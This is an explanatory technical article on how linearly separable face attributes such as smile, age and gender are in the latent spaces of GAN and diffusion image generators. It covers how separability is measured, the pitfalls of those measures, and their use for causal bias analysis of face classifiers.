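# Linear separability of image attributes in generative models' latent spaces, and its use in causal analysis

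## Image generators, latent codes and linear classifiers

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The latent space is the space of all such codes. One code might produce a smiling woman with long hair, and another an old man in eyeglasses. Any order among the codes comes from training the network on a large collection of photographs, not from anyone assigning meanings to the numbers. Yet researchers have found that a very simple classifier, given only the code, can often predict whether the picture will show a smile, eyeglasses or an old face. An attribute is a nameable property of an image, such as smiling. It is linearly separable to the degree that one flat boundary in the latent space divides the codes whose images have it from those whose images lack it.

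The boundary gives a direction in which to move a code to edit the picture. Since around 2020, researchers have also used such edits to ask causal questions, for example whether hair length changes the answer of a program that classifies faces by gender. Most of the founding measurements date from 2018 to 2022 and concern a kind of generator that others have since displaced, so the date and model of each result matter.

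### From code to picture

A generator is a function g that takes a code z and returns an image x = g(z). *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained face generator as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gives the same face. To make a new face, one draws a code of 512 random numbers from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1) and runs the network on it. The latent code is worth studying because, if nothing else varies, any difference between two images must come from a difference between their codes.

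Generators differ in how they learn g. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks against each other, an arrangement now known as a GAN. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's accuracy and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator err more often. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to police and counterfeiters, who both improve through competition until the fake notes pass for real ones. In theory, training ends with the discriminator outputting one half for every image. After training, the generator can turn a code into an image in a single pass, without the discriminator.

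A diffusion model generates an image in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, defined a process that adds a little random noise to a training image at each of 1,000 steps until almost only noise remains, and trained a network to predict the noise in a partly degraded image. To generate an image, they started from pure noise and ran the network 1,000 times, each time subtracting some of the predicted noise and adding a little fresh noise. Because of the fresh noise, the starting noise alone does not determine the image. A later sampling method, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), leaves out the fresh noise, so the image is a deterministic function of the starting noise.

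Diffusion models and the closely related flow-based models now dominate generative modelling, according to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Research on linear separability nevertheless developed around GANs, largely because a GAN has a compact latent space that is easy to find.

### Where the latent spaces are

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) presented StyleGAN, the GAN behind many of the results on faces, in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its input is a code of 512 random numbers from a space called Z. An eight-layer mapping network converts this code into another 512-dimensional code in an intermediate space, W. For each layer of the network that draws the image, another learned step converts the W code into styles, which are numbers that rescale the layer's channels (the separate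 feature maps from which the network builds the picture). The space of these style values is called S. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 of them in StyleGAN2, the successor model, at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

StyleGAN maps codes from Z to W to reduce the mixing of attributes. Karras and colleagues argued that some mixing is unavoidable in Z because codes there must follow a fixed distribution, whatever the training photographs look like. Codes in W do not have to follow a fixed distribution. StyleGAN also takes in random noise at every layer. In tests by Karras and colleagues, this noise left identity and pose unaffected but rearranged individual hairs, so anyone comparing two StyleGAN pictures closely has to hold the noise fixed along with the code.

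In diffusion models, the nearest counterpart of Z is the starting noise, but it is as large as the image itself (196,608 numbers for a 256 by 256 pixel colour picture) and carries little meaning. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) took the noise codes of two face photographs and generated pictures from codes in between. The pictures shared the overall composition and background colours of the originals but resembled neither person.

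A better candidate lies inside the denoising network. In many diffusion models this network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small, deep stack of features and then expands it again. The features at the narrowest point, collected over all the denoising steps, make up h-space. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) studied a face model where these features amount to 32,768 numbers at each step. When they swapped the features between two generated faces and kept all the noise the same, high-level content such as gender swapped too, but each image kept its own background. So h-space controls much of what a viewer would name in a picture but, unlike a GAN's code, does not determine the whole image. A direction for smiling needed only a few labelled examples to stabilize in h-space, compared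 with more than 200 in the starting noise. *FLUID* (2025), a later method for disguising the identity of a face, also makes its edits in h-space.

However, a model without a U-Net has no such bottleneck. Diffusion transformers process the image as a sequence of patches and can match or surpass the U-Net without its built-in spatial structure, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Xu and colleagues note that the representations inside diffusion and flow-based models are scattered across layers and time steps, and that the way to extract them varies with the task. *ColorwAI* (2024), a study of colour variants for textiles, described the existence of a suitable semantic latent space in diffusion models as still under discussion. Results from h-space should probably be retested on transformer models before being applied to them.

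Preechakul and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a latent code. Their diffusion autoencoder includes an encoder, a network that compresses an image into 512 numbers, which the denoising network receives as an extra input. When they kept these numbers and redrew the noise, only minor details of hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed, but changing the numbers produced a different person. This semantic code resembles a code in W in size and role.

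### Who decides that a face is smiling

To find a boundary, researchers need labeled codes. They sample a code, generate the picture and record whether it shows the attribute. A generated face does not belong to a real person, so there is no true age or gender to look up, and a person or a program has to judge the picture.

An auxiliary classifier, a separate network trained to recognise an attribute in photographs, can label generated images automatically. Karras and colleagues trained 40 of them, one for each yes-or-no attribute marked in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. For each attribute they labelled 200,000 generated images and discarded the half on which the classifier was least confident. Shen and colleagues trained one network to predict several attributes at once and scored 500,000 images. For each attribute they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000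 lowest-scoring images, because the network was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. Rare attributes are another problem. When Wu and colleagues labelled StyleGAN2 faces with 40 classifiers, only 31 attributes were both present in more than 5% of the images and absent from more than 5%. Neckties, for example, were too rare.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, had people rather than a classifier label the generated faces, because they were concerned that a classifier's own biases would affect the labels. If a classifier treated long hair as evidence of being female, for example, a "gender" boundary fitted to its labels would partly be a hair-length boundary. They began with 5,000 images to find the boundaries, paid online workers 1.2 cents a rating, and collected five ratings of each attribute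 for each image. The raters mostly agreed, with a typical spread of about a tenth of the scale for most attributes.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also state that a label such as "gender" or "age" describes only how a casual observer perceives the face. The same is true of labels from a classifier, which may also differ from what a person would perceive. Human ratings seem better when the final question is about bias, but they limit how many images can be labeled, and most of the literature relies on classifiers.

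### Hyperplane, normal vector and signed distance

Take a toy generator whose code has only two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), so that every code is a point on a sheet of paper. Mark each point black if its picture shows a smile and white if it does not. A linear classifier is a straight line that puts the black points on one side and the white points on the other, as nearly as it can. Suppose the best line is

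0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂ − 0.5 = 0.

The normal vector n = (0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to the line, has length 1 (since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1), and points towards the smiling side. The left-hand side of the equation, in general n·z + b, is the signed distance of a code z from the line. It is positive on the smiling side, negative on the other side, and zero on the line. The code A = (1, 1) has signed distance 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the classifier predicts a smile. The code B = (−0.5, 0.5) has signed distance −0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the classifier predicts no smile.

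Moving B one unit along the normal vector, to (0.1, 1.3), raises the signed distance by one, from −0.4 to 0.6, and flips the prediction. Moving B one unit parallel to the line, to (0.3, −0.1), leaves the signed distance at −0.4. The normal vector is therefore the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. With 512 numbers instead of two, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of 511 dimensions, and the arithmetic stays the same.

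Several procedures can choose the hyperplane. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, with a penalty for points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum w·z + b into a probability and picks the w and b that make the observed labels most likely. In the toy case, weights of (1.8, 2.4) and an offset of −1.5 would give A a 94% chance of smiling and B a 23% chance. Dividing the weights and offset by 3, the length of the weight vector, gives the same n and the same line as before. Karras and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used SVMs. Balakrishnan and colleagues used SVMs for yes-or-no attributes such as smiling, and ridge regression, which fits a graded score, for attributes such as age and skin colour.

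Shen and colleagues found that the offset b was small and left it out, so their hyperplanes pass through the origin. For random codes in Z, the signed distance to such a hyperplane therefore follows the same standard bell curve as the individual numbers in the code, and about 95% of codes lie within two units of the boundary. An edit of five units moves a typical code well outside the region of codes that the generator normally receives.

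### Readable, changeable, causal

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a generator "encodes" smiling.

An attribute is readable from a latent code if a classifier can predict it from that code. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) tests this by training a single linear layer, with the same loss as logistic regression, to identify patients with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) from the 512-number codes of their chest scans. The test involves no editing. Preechakul and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the semantic codes of real face photographs and reached an average AUROC of 0.925 over 40 attributes, against 0.891 for codes in StyleGAN's W. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Part of this gap may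 not be due to W itself, since StyleGAN has no encoder and a search for the code of a real photograph finds only an approximate match.

Another claim is that the attribute is changeable, meaning that moving the code along some direction, usually the normal vector, changes the attribute in the picture. An attribute can be readable without being changeable. *Diffusion Bridge AutoEncoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024) gives the usual recipe, in which adding a positive multiple of w to the code raises the classifier's score, w·z + b. The score rises by construction, whether or not the picture changes. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ always rise and fall together in some latent space, but the generator uses only z₁ to draw the mouth. A classifier with all its weight on z₂ would identify smiles perfectly, but adding to z₂ would not change the mouth. Testing whether an attribute is changeable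 therefore requires generating the edited image and measuring its attributes again. Shen and colleagues did this with 2,000 generated faces, separately from their test of how well the hyperplanes classified. They found that the target scores moved as intended and that scores for other attributes often moved too.

A causal claim goes further because it concerns an outcome beyond the edited attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues studied whether hair length, among other things, causes a gender classifier to make mistakes. In their first, uncorrected edits, shorter hair came with a more masculine face, so either change could have caused a mistake on such a picture. A causal conclusion needs an edit that changes hair length alone, or an analysis that accounts for whatever else changed. The same caution applies to asking whether one attribute causes another within a generator. The following sections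 cover tests of each step, from reading an attribute in the latent code to changing it, and from changing it to drawing a causal conclusion.

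## What linear separability is and how it is measured

A set of labelled latent codes is linearly separable in the strict sense if a single hyperplane puts every code with the attribute on one side and every code without it on the other. This means that some weight vector w and offset b make w·z + b positive for every code z with the attribute and negative for every code without it. For example, four codes at the corners of a square are not linearly separable if the two smiling faces sit at opposite corners and the two unsmiling faces at the others, because any straight line with both smiling faces on one side also has at least one unsmiling face on that side. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, gives an equivalent test, which is that the convex hulls of the two groups do not overlap. In two dimensions, a group's convex hull is the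 shape a rubber band would take around its points.

One mislabelled image deep inside the wrong group is enough to break strict separability, even among 100,000 codes. Strict separability is also a property of a finite sample, whereas a claim about a generator concerns every code it might receive.

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, the first version of the InterFaceGAN study, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) assumed strict separability, meaning that for any yes-or-no attribute there is a hyperplane with the same answer everywhere on each side. They tested five attributes on Progressive GAN, an older face generator without a W space. The boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of the held-out images that the labelling network had scored most confidently, but only 75.3% to 90.3% of the other 480,000. The researchers took both ranges as support for the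 assumption. The lower range contradicts the assumption as stated, unless the labels are wrong, because up to a quarter of the codes lie on the wrong side. The figures instead support a graded notion of separability, measured by how well the best hyperplane predicts the attribute for newly drawn codes.

### StyleGAN's separability score

Karras and colleagues turned the graded notion into a single number. For each of the 40 CelebA attributes, the procedure runs as follows:

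1. Take the 100,000 labelled codes that remain after dropping the less confident half of the 200,000 generated images.
2. Fit a linear SVM that predicts the label from the code. The code is z for a traditional generator and w for a style-based one.
3. Compute the conditional entropy H(Y|X), where X is the side of the hyperplane on which a code lies and Y is the classifier's label.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known:

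H(Y|X) = −Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) ln P(y|x).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If 1% of the labels on each side of the hyperplane are wrong, the entropy is −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99, or about 0.056 nats. A perfect hyperplane gives 0. For an attribute that half of the images have, a hyperplane that gives no information about the attribute has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

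The separability score is the exponential of the summed conditional entropies of all 40 attributes, exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ)). Its best value is 1. The score doubles when one balanced attribute goes from perfectly separable to not separable at all, because the exponential turns the sum into a product.

Karras and colleagues computed the score for several generators they had trained on FFHQ, their collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. The last column below is the average entropy per attribute, calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the score and dividing it by 40.

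| Generator (2018) | Space | Separability score | Average per attribute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 10.78 | 0.059 |
| Traditional, eight-layer mapping network | Z | 170.29 | 0.128 |
| Traditional, eight-layer mapping network | W | 6.52 | 0.047 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 9.88 | 0.057 |
| Style-based, one-layer mapping network | W | 6.81 | 0.048 |
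| Style-based, two-layer mapping network | W | 6.25 | 0.046 |
| Style-based, eight-layer mapping network | W | 3.79 | 0.033 |

The second and third rows describe the same generator. Every image it produces has a code in both Z and W, yet the separability score is 170.29 in Z and 6.52 in W. Separability is therefore a property of a particular latent space, and it makes little sense to call an attribute "separable in StyleGAN" without naming the space. The bad score in Z is probably a side effect of the mapping network, which sits between Z and the layers that generate the image, so training does not require the attributes to be neatly arranged in Z. Karras and colleagues regard the result as evidence that an input space can be arbitrarily entangled.

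The exponential exaggerates the differences between scores. If all attributes were balanced, with errors spread evenly over the two sides, an average of 0.033 nats would correspond to 99.5% accuracy, 0.059 to 98.9% and 0.128 to 97.2%. The 45-fold gap between the best and worst scores would then come from a difference of about two percentage points in accuracy per attribute, measured on the images that are easiest to classify. An average can also hide large differences between attributes. A score of 4, close to the best in the table, could mean that 38 attributes are perfectly separable and two balanced ones are not separable at all.

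Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the number of attributes, the labelling classifiers, the filter and the base of the logarithm. *TunaGAN* (2019) reused the measure for three attributes, with only 3,000 codes to train each SVM, and reported 2.21 for gender in Z. A yes-or-no attribute cannot score above 2 with natural logarithms, so the entropy was most likely computed in bits (base 2) and the exponential in base e, which allows scores up to 2.72. This does not affect the table's ranking of W ahead of Z (1.90 against 2.21 for gender), but its scores are not comparable with StyleGAN's.

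### From accuracy to correlation

Classification accuracy is easier to interpret than the score, and Shen and colleagues used it to compare latent spaces. In StyleGAN, boundaries in both Z and W separated the confidently labelled images well, but boundaries in W did much better on the remaining images. Shen and colleagues suspected that Z did worse partly because some ambiguous faces were labelled wrongly.

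It is less obvious how good an accuracy of 75% is. One way to find out is to convert it into a correlation. Suppose that every picture has an underlying score s, such as how old the face looks, and that the label is "yes" when s is above zero. Let t be the signed distance of the code from the hyperplane, scaled to have variance 1. Assume that s and t are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation r. Then, with s also scaled to variance 1,

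s = r·t + √(1 − r²)·u,

where u is Gaussian noise independent of t.

Now plot each picture as a point with coordinates (t, u). The cloud of points is round, so every angle around the centre is equally likely. The hyperplane predicts "yes" wherever t > 0, which is the right half of the plot. The true label is "yes" wherever s > 0, which is another half of the plot, tilted by the angle arccos(r). The two halves disagree in two opposite wedges, each with the angle arccos(r), out of a full turn of 2π. The chance of a wrong prediction is therefore arccos(r)/π, and

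accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π.

This is a classical result called Sheppard's formula. The lecture text *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves it with the same argument about angles, and theoretical computer scientists still use it, for example in *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026).

Solving for r gives r = cos(π(1 − accuracy)). An accuracy of 50% means r = 0, 75% means r of about 0.71, and 90% means r of about 0.95. The signed distance accounts for a share r² of the variance in the score. For a face's age score, that share is one half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. InterFaceGAN models the attribute score as a constant times the signed distance, which would require r = 1 and an accuracy of 100%.

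The conversion is rough because its assumptions only partly hold. In Z the signed distance is exactly Gaussian, but the score need not be. For example, eyeglasses are usually either present or absent, so their score should have two peaks. Codes in W are not Gaussian. The formula also requires a balanced attribute and correct labels. If a hyperplane agrees with the true attribute on 90% of images and the labelling network mislabels a random 10%, the measured accuracy is 82%, and the formula gives an r of 0.84 instead of 0.95.

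### Rare attributes and discarded images

Both measures are misleading for rare attributes. If 2% of images have an attribute, a classifier that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. The side of the hyperplane carries no information about the label, so the conditional entropy equals the entropy of the label, −0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98, or 0.098 nats. A balanced attribute whose hyperplane is right 98% of the time on each side has the same conditional entropy. The two attributes therefore contribute equally to the separability score, even though only the balanced one has been separated almost completely.

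This can be corrected by measuring the share of the initial uncertainty that a classifier removes. The always-"no" classifier removes none of the initial 0.098 nats, while the balanced hyperplane removes 86% of the initial 0.693 nats. Averaging the accuracies on "yes" and "no" images also works, giving 50% for the always-"no" classifier and 98% for the hyperplane. The separability score makes neither correction. Some of the 40 attributes are rare, so a good score may partly reflect how seldom the generator produces them. Wu and colleagues left out such attributes, which avoids most of this problem.

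Dropping ambiguous images also distorts the measurement, because it raises accuracy without any change in the generator or the hyperplane. Under the Gaussian assumptions above, a hyperplane for a balanced attribute with r = 0.71 is right on 75% of all images. Its accuracy rises to 87.5% if only the half with the most extreme scores is kept, as in StyleGAN's measure, and to 99% if only the top 2% and the bottom 2% are kept, as Shen and colleagues did. These figures are close to what Shen and colleagues measured for age on Progressive GAN, which was 97.9% on the extreme images and 75.3% on the rest.

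By the same reasoning, a balanced attribute at StyleGAN's average of 0.033 nats, with 99.5% accuracy on the confident half, would reach only about 89% on all images. Filtering is still defensible for finding a direction, but it gives a poor estimate of how many faces lie on the wrong side of the boundary. The unfiltered accuracy is better for that, even though it includes label errors.

The filter can also discard most of the positive images for a rare attribute, if the labelling classifier is less sure about them than about the many negative ones. If it discards all of them, the entropy is zero and the attribute counts as perfectly separable.

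### How many random labels a hyperplane can fit

A hyperplane in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to separate labels that have nothing to do with the images. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, makes this exact. Take n points in p dimensions in general position, meaning without special alignments such as three points on a line. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label them "yes" or "no", a hyperplane with an offset can produce

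2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. Four points on a sheet of paper allow 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. For the corners of a square, the two missing ones are those that pair opposite corners. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), which restates the theorem, notes that most labellings of interest are not separable in the original space.

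Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random coin-flip labels are linearly separable. With p = 512, this probability is over 99.99% for 900 codes, about 80% for 1,000, exactly 50% for 1,026 and about 1% for 1,100. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a Gaussian approximation for calculating such figures quickly. The probability falls from near 1 to near 0 at around two points per dimension, and the drop becomes sharper as the numbers of points and dimensions grow.

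The limit is higher when the two groups are unequal in size. Kuchelmeister sets out a threshold, due to Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur, for Gaussian codes with random but unbalanced labels. For an attribute present in 2% of codes, the threshold is about 0.087 dimensions per code, so in 512 dimensions a hyperplane can usually separate random labels on as many as 5,900 codes. Only about 120 of those codes are positive, and the hyperplane only has to separate them from the rest. The limit also rises with the number of dimensions. In an h-space of 32,768 dimensions, a perfect fit on the training codes is almost uninformative unless there are more than about 65,000 of them.

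For this reason, accuracy should be measured on codes that the classifier did not see in training. Shen and colleagues fitted each boundary on 14,000 codes and tested it on 6,000 others. Karras and colleagues describe no such split, but with 100,000 codes in 512 dimensions, overfitting should have little effect. A least-squares hyperplane fitted to that many codes with balanced random labels would classify only about 53% of them correctly.

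A further check applies to probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal values. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of a language model called ELMo. As a control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high control accuracy means it could have memorised nearly everything. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

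The random-label control transfers only partly to latent codes. In language, the same words recur in training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise a word's random label and reuse it on new text. A freshly drawn latent code never recurs, so random labels will give chance accuracy on held-out codes whatever the classifier. For latent codes, random labels are mostly useful for showing how far a fit on the training codes can be trusted. Even in language, control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one.

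Selectivity remains a standard tool, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the answer to inflated probe accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether language models have seen test questions in training, adds a control that seems more useful for faces. The control is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two groups being compared. A comparable check for a face generator would measure how well the gender boundary predicts long hair. If it does nearly as well as the long-hair boundary, the long-hair boundary may be little more than a copy of the gender boundary.

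### Disentanglement and smoothness

Karras and colleagues introduced the separability score as a measure of disentanglement, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a survey, presents it the same way. Karras and colleagues say that the various definitions of disentanglement share the aim of a latent space made up of linear subspaces, each of which controls one factor of variation. Separability is only part of that aim, because attributes can be perfectly separable and still entangled. For example, two attributes in Z could be strictly separable by boundaries whose normal vectors meet at an angle of 60 degrees. Each would have a conditional entropy of zero, so the separability score would be perfect. But moving a code one unit along the first normal vector would also move it half a unit towards the positive side of the second boundary, since cos 60° = 0.5.

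Shen and colleagues treat attributes as disentangled when the normal vectors of their separating hyperplanes are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues used two other measures. Disentanglement is the degree to which each single number in the code affects only one attribute, and completeness is the degree to which each attribute depends on only one number. They found S significantly better disentangled than W on these measures. Such measures depend on the individual coordinates, so rotating the whole latent space would change them but would not affect linear separability.

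Karras and colleagues proposed a second measure, perceptual path length, which needs no attributes or labels. They choose two random codes and a point on the path between them, then generate one image at that point and another one ten-thousandth of the path further on. They compare the two images using a network-based distance that other researchers had fitted to human judgements of similarity, and divide the result by the square of the step. The path length is the average over 100,000 image pairs. A low value means pictures change smoothly as the code moves. In W the path is a straight line, and in Z it follows a sphere, which suits the Gaussian codes better. The full version samples points anywhere along the path, and the endpoint version samples only at its ends.

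Path length and separability can rank generators differently. The traditional generator had a full path length of 412.0 and a separability score of 10.78. An early style-based version, before Karras and colleagues added the per-layer noise inputs, had a longer path, 446.2, but a much better (lower) separability score, 3.61. Its path was longer partly because a straight line in W can cross regions that the mapping network never reaches, where the generator produces poor images. When path length is measured only at the endpoints, which are always codes that the generator could normally receive, the style-based version had the shorter path (376.6 against 415.3).

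Adding the noise inputs then cut the full path length from 446.2 to 200.5, while the separability score barely changed, from 3.61 to 3.54. This may be because a generator without separate noise has to derive the placement of hairs and pores from the latent code, so these details shift with every small step. Those shifts would lengthen the path without changing which side of an attribute's boundary an image falls on. A generator that produced the same face for every latent code would have a path length of zero, but its attributes could not be edited.

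Neither measure tests whether an attribute changes in proportion to the distance from its boundary. *LARGE* (2021) used that distance to estimate graded quantities such as age and head pose. For age, the SVM in StyleGAN's latent space classified 82% of validation images correctly, against 88% for the best competing set of image features, yet distance from the StyleGAN boundary was better for ranking faces by age. *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs* (2022) found no established metric for this kind of linearity and proposed the Attribute Linearity Score. This is the mean squared deviation of an attribute's score, along a path in latent space, from a straight line between its values at the two ends, so lower is better.

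## Why some attributes are easier to separate than others

StyleGAN's separability score combines 40 attributes into one number, so it does not show which of them a flat boundary separates well. The 2019 InterFaceGAN experiment reports separate results for five attributes in one generator, Progressive GAN. For each attribute, Shen and colleagues fitted a linear SVM to 70% of the 20,000 most clearly labelled faces, then tested it on the other 30% and on the remaining 480,000 faces.

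| Attribute | Accuracy on held-out clear images (%) | Accuracy on the other 480,000 images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose (facing left or right) | 100.0 | 90.3 | 9.7 |
| Gender | 98.7 | 84.2 | 14.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 80.1 | 15.5 |
| Smile | 96.9 | 78.5 | 18.4 |
| Age | 97.9 | 75.3 | 22.6 |

Some drop is inevitable because the clearest images tend to come from codes far from the boundary. But the size of the drop varies by attribute, and the ranking changes. Age falls from third on the clear images to last on the rest, while eyeglasses rise from last to third.

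For some attributes, the hyperplane also misclassifies more of the clearest images than expected. Under the Gaussian assumptions behind Sheppard's formula, a hyperplane that is right on about 80% of all images should be right on more than 99.5% of the clearest ones, but the measured figures are 96.9% for smiles and 95.6% for eyeglasses. Borderline faces cannot account for these errors, so there must be another cause, such as a curved boundary, bad labels, or too few real examples of the attribute.

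### Combinations missing from the training photographs

Karras and colleagues explain curved boundaries with the example of a photograph collection that contains no long-haired men. A generator that draws its codes from Z has to turn every code into a plausible picture and produce each combination of attributes about as often as it appears in the photographs. No part of Z can therefore produce long-haired men, so the mapping from codes to pictures has to bend to exclude that combination.

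If a generator never produces long-haired men, its latent-space boundaries for gender and hair length must be parallel, or at least one must be bent. In two dimensions, straight boundaries that are not parallel cross and divide the plane into four regions. One of these regions corresponds to long-haired men, and a Gaussian latent code will sometimes fall in it. If the boundaries are parallel, both attributes are perfectly separable, but every step towards long hair is also a step away from "male". The same holds for hyperplanes in 512 dimensions.

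A straight line separates an attribute less accurately when the true boundary bends. Suppose the three remaining combinations are equally common and each takes up a 120-degree sector of the sheet. Men then occupy a wedge, and the best straight line for separating it from the rest classifies only about 91% of codes correctly, even with perfect labels.

Codes in W do not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the fourth corner empty and keep both boundaries straight. Karras and colleagues expect training to favour this, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a representation that separates the factors. W's better separability scores agree with this explanation but do not test it directly, and the long-haired men are only an illustration. A direct test would be to remove one combination from a training set and measure the boundaries again. Karras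 and colleagues also note that the artificial datasets made for disentanglement research contain every combination equally often, which hides the problem.

Shen and colleagues gave two reasons why W separated StyleGAN's less clear images much better than Z did. The layers that generate the image receive the W code, not the Z code. Attributes in real photographs also may not follow a normal distribution, and W, unlike Z, is free to match the distribution they do follow. They also suspected wrong labels, but these do not explain the gap, because each StyleGAN image has a code in both spaces and only one label, so a wrong label counts against both boundaries.

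W also did better than Progressive GAN's Z, although that comparison mixes two generators and two sets of training photographs.

### Correlated attributes

Correlation between two attributes does not by itself require a curved boundary, because two flat boundaries can produce it by meeting at an angle other than 90 degrees. In the earlier example, where the normal vectors were 60 degrees apart, both attributes were perfectly separable but entangled. If each were present in half the pictures, they would be both present or both absent in two thirds of them. Flat boundaries have to be parallel only when some combination of the attributes never occurs.

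Across 500,000 faces generated by Progressive GAN, the scores for gender and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.47, gender and age 0.42, and age and eyeglasses 0.35. Smile and pose were nearly uncorrelated with the other attributes. Yet gender was the second most separable attribute, and smile was the second least separable. Five attributes are too few to establish a pattern, but these give no sign that correlation lowers separability.

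Correlation between attributes can also raise the measured accuracy. If eyeglasses and gender have a correlation of 0.47 and both attributes are balanced, Sheppard's formula gives an accuracy of about 66% for guessing eyeglasses from the gender score alone. A boundary for eyeglasses can gain some of this accuracy by separating gender instead of glasses, and it will then fail mostly on women who wear glasses and men who do not.

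These correlations come largely from the training photographs, where Shen and colleagues found nearly the same ones as in the generated faces. Smile and gender were unrelated in CelebA-HQ, the celebrity photographs used for Progressive GAN, but linked in FFHQ, the Flickr photographs used for StyleGAN. An attribute may therefore be easier to separate in one generator than in another with the same architecture if they were trained on different photographs.

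### Rare attributes

Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces partly because Progressive GAN rarely drew eyeglasses. To get 10,000 positive examples from 500,000 images, at least 2% of the images must have the attribute. If fewer do, the "positive" examples will include faces that lack it. This might be why eyeglasses had the lowest accuracy on the clear images.

The 80.1% accuracy for eyeglasses on the remaining images is hard to reconcile with glasses being rare. Shen and colleagues found that their boundaries passed close to the origin, and any hyperplane through the origin of Z has half of all codes on each side. If 5% of the faces wore glasses, at least 45% of the codes would be on the wrong side, so accuracy could not exceed 55%. To reach 80.1%, about 30% or more of the images must have been labelled as wearing glasses. A low cut-off for turning scores into "yes" and "no" labels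 could explain this. Either way, the eyeglasses figure is not closely comparable with the other four.

Rarity affects the generator as well as the measurement. Karras and colleagues note that generative models have trouble learning the sparse regions of their training data. A generator trained on few examples of an attribute may draw it badly or in only a few forms, and the boundary is then fitted to those forms.

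### Graded and subjective attributes

Age varies continuously, so a yes-or-no label needs a cutoff, and a 44-year-old face and a 46-year-old face may receive opposite labels although they look alike. This probably explains much of the 22.6-point drop for age. Pose also varies continuously, yet it had the highest accuracy of all the attributes, so continuous variation alone doesn't make an attribute hard to separate. One difference is that Shen and colleagues computed pose from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners, and there is an obvious line between left and right but not between young and old.

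Predicting the degree of an attribute directly avoids the need for a cut. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) did this for 34 attributes in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*. They generated 1,004 faces with StyleGAN2 and had at least 30 people rate each face on each attribute, collecting over a million judgements. They then used linear regression to predict the average rating from the face's code in W, which worked better than Z in all their analyses.

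For most attributes, the prediction explained between 50% and almost 80% of the variance in the average ratings of faces left out of the fit. By Sheppard's formula, a hyperplane that split such an attribute at its middle value would classify about 75% to 85% of faces correctly. These accuracies are close to Shen and colleagues' figures for unfiltered images, although the generator, the latent space and the source of the labels were different.

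Linear prediction worked less well for how typical, how familiar and how gay a face looked, possibly because raters disagreed about these attributes. Peterson and colleagues estimated how well any model could do by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random halves and comparing the halves' averages. For "familiar" and "looks like you", the linear prediction came close to this ceiling, so the poor fit mostly reflects disagreement between people. A face looks familiar partly because it resembles someone the rater knows, and the latent code contains no information about those people.

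"Black" had a larger gap between prediction and ceiling than most attributes. Peterson and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that StyleGAN2 had produced too few Black faces, but they could not rule out a limitation of the latent codes.

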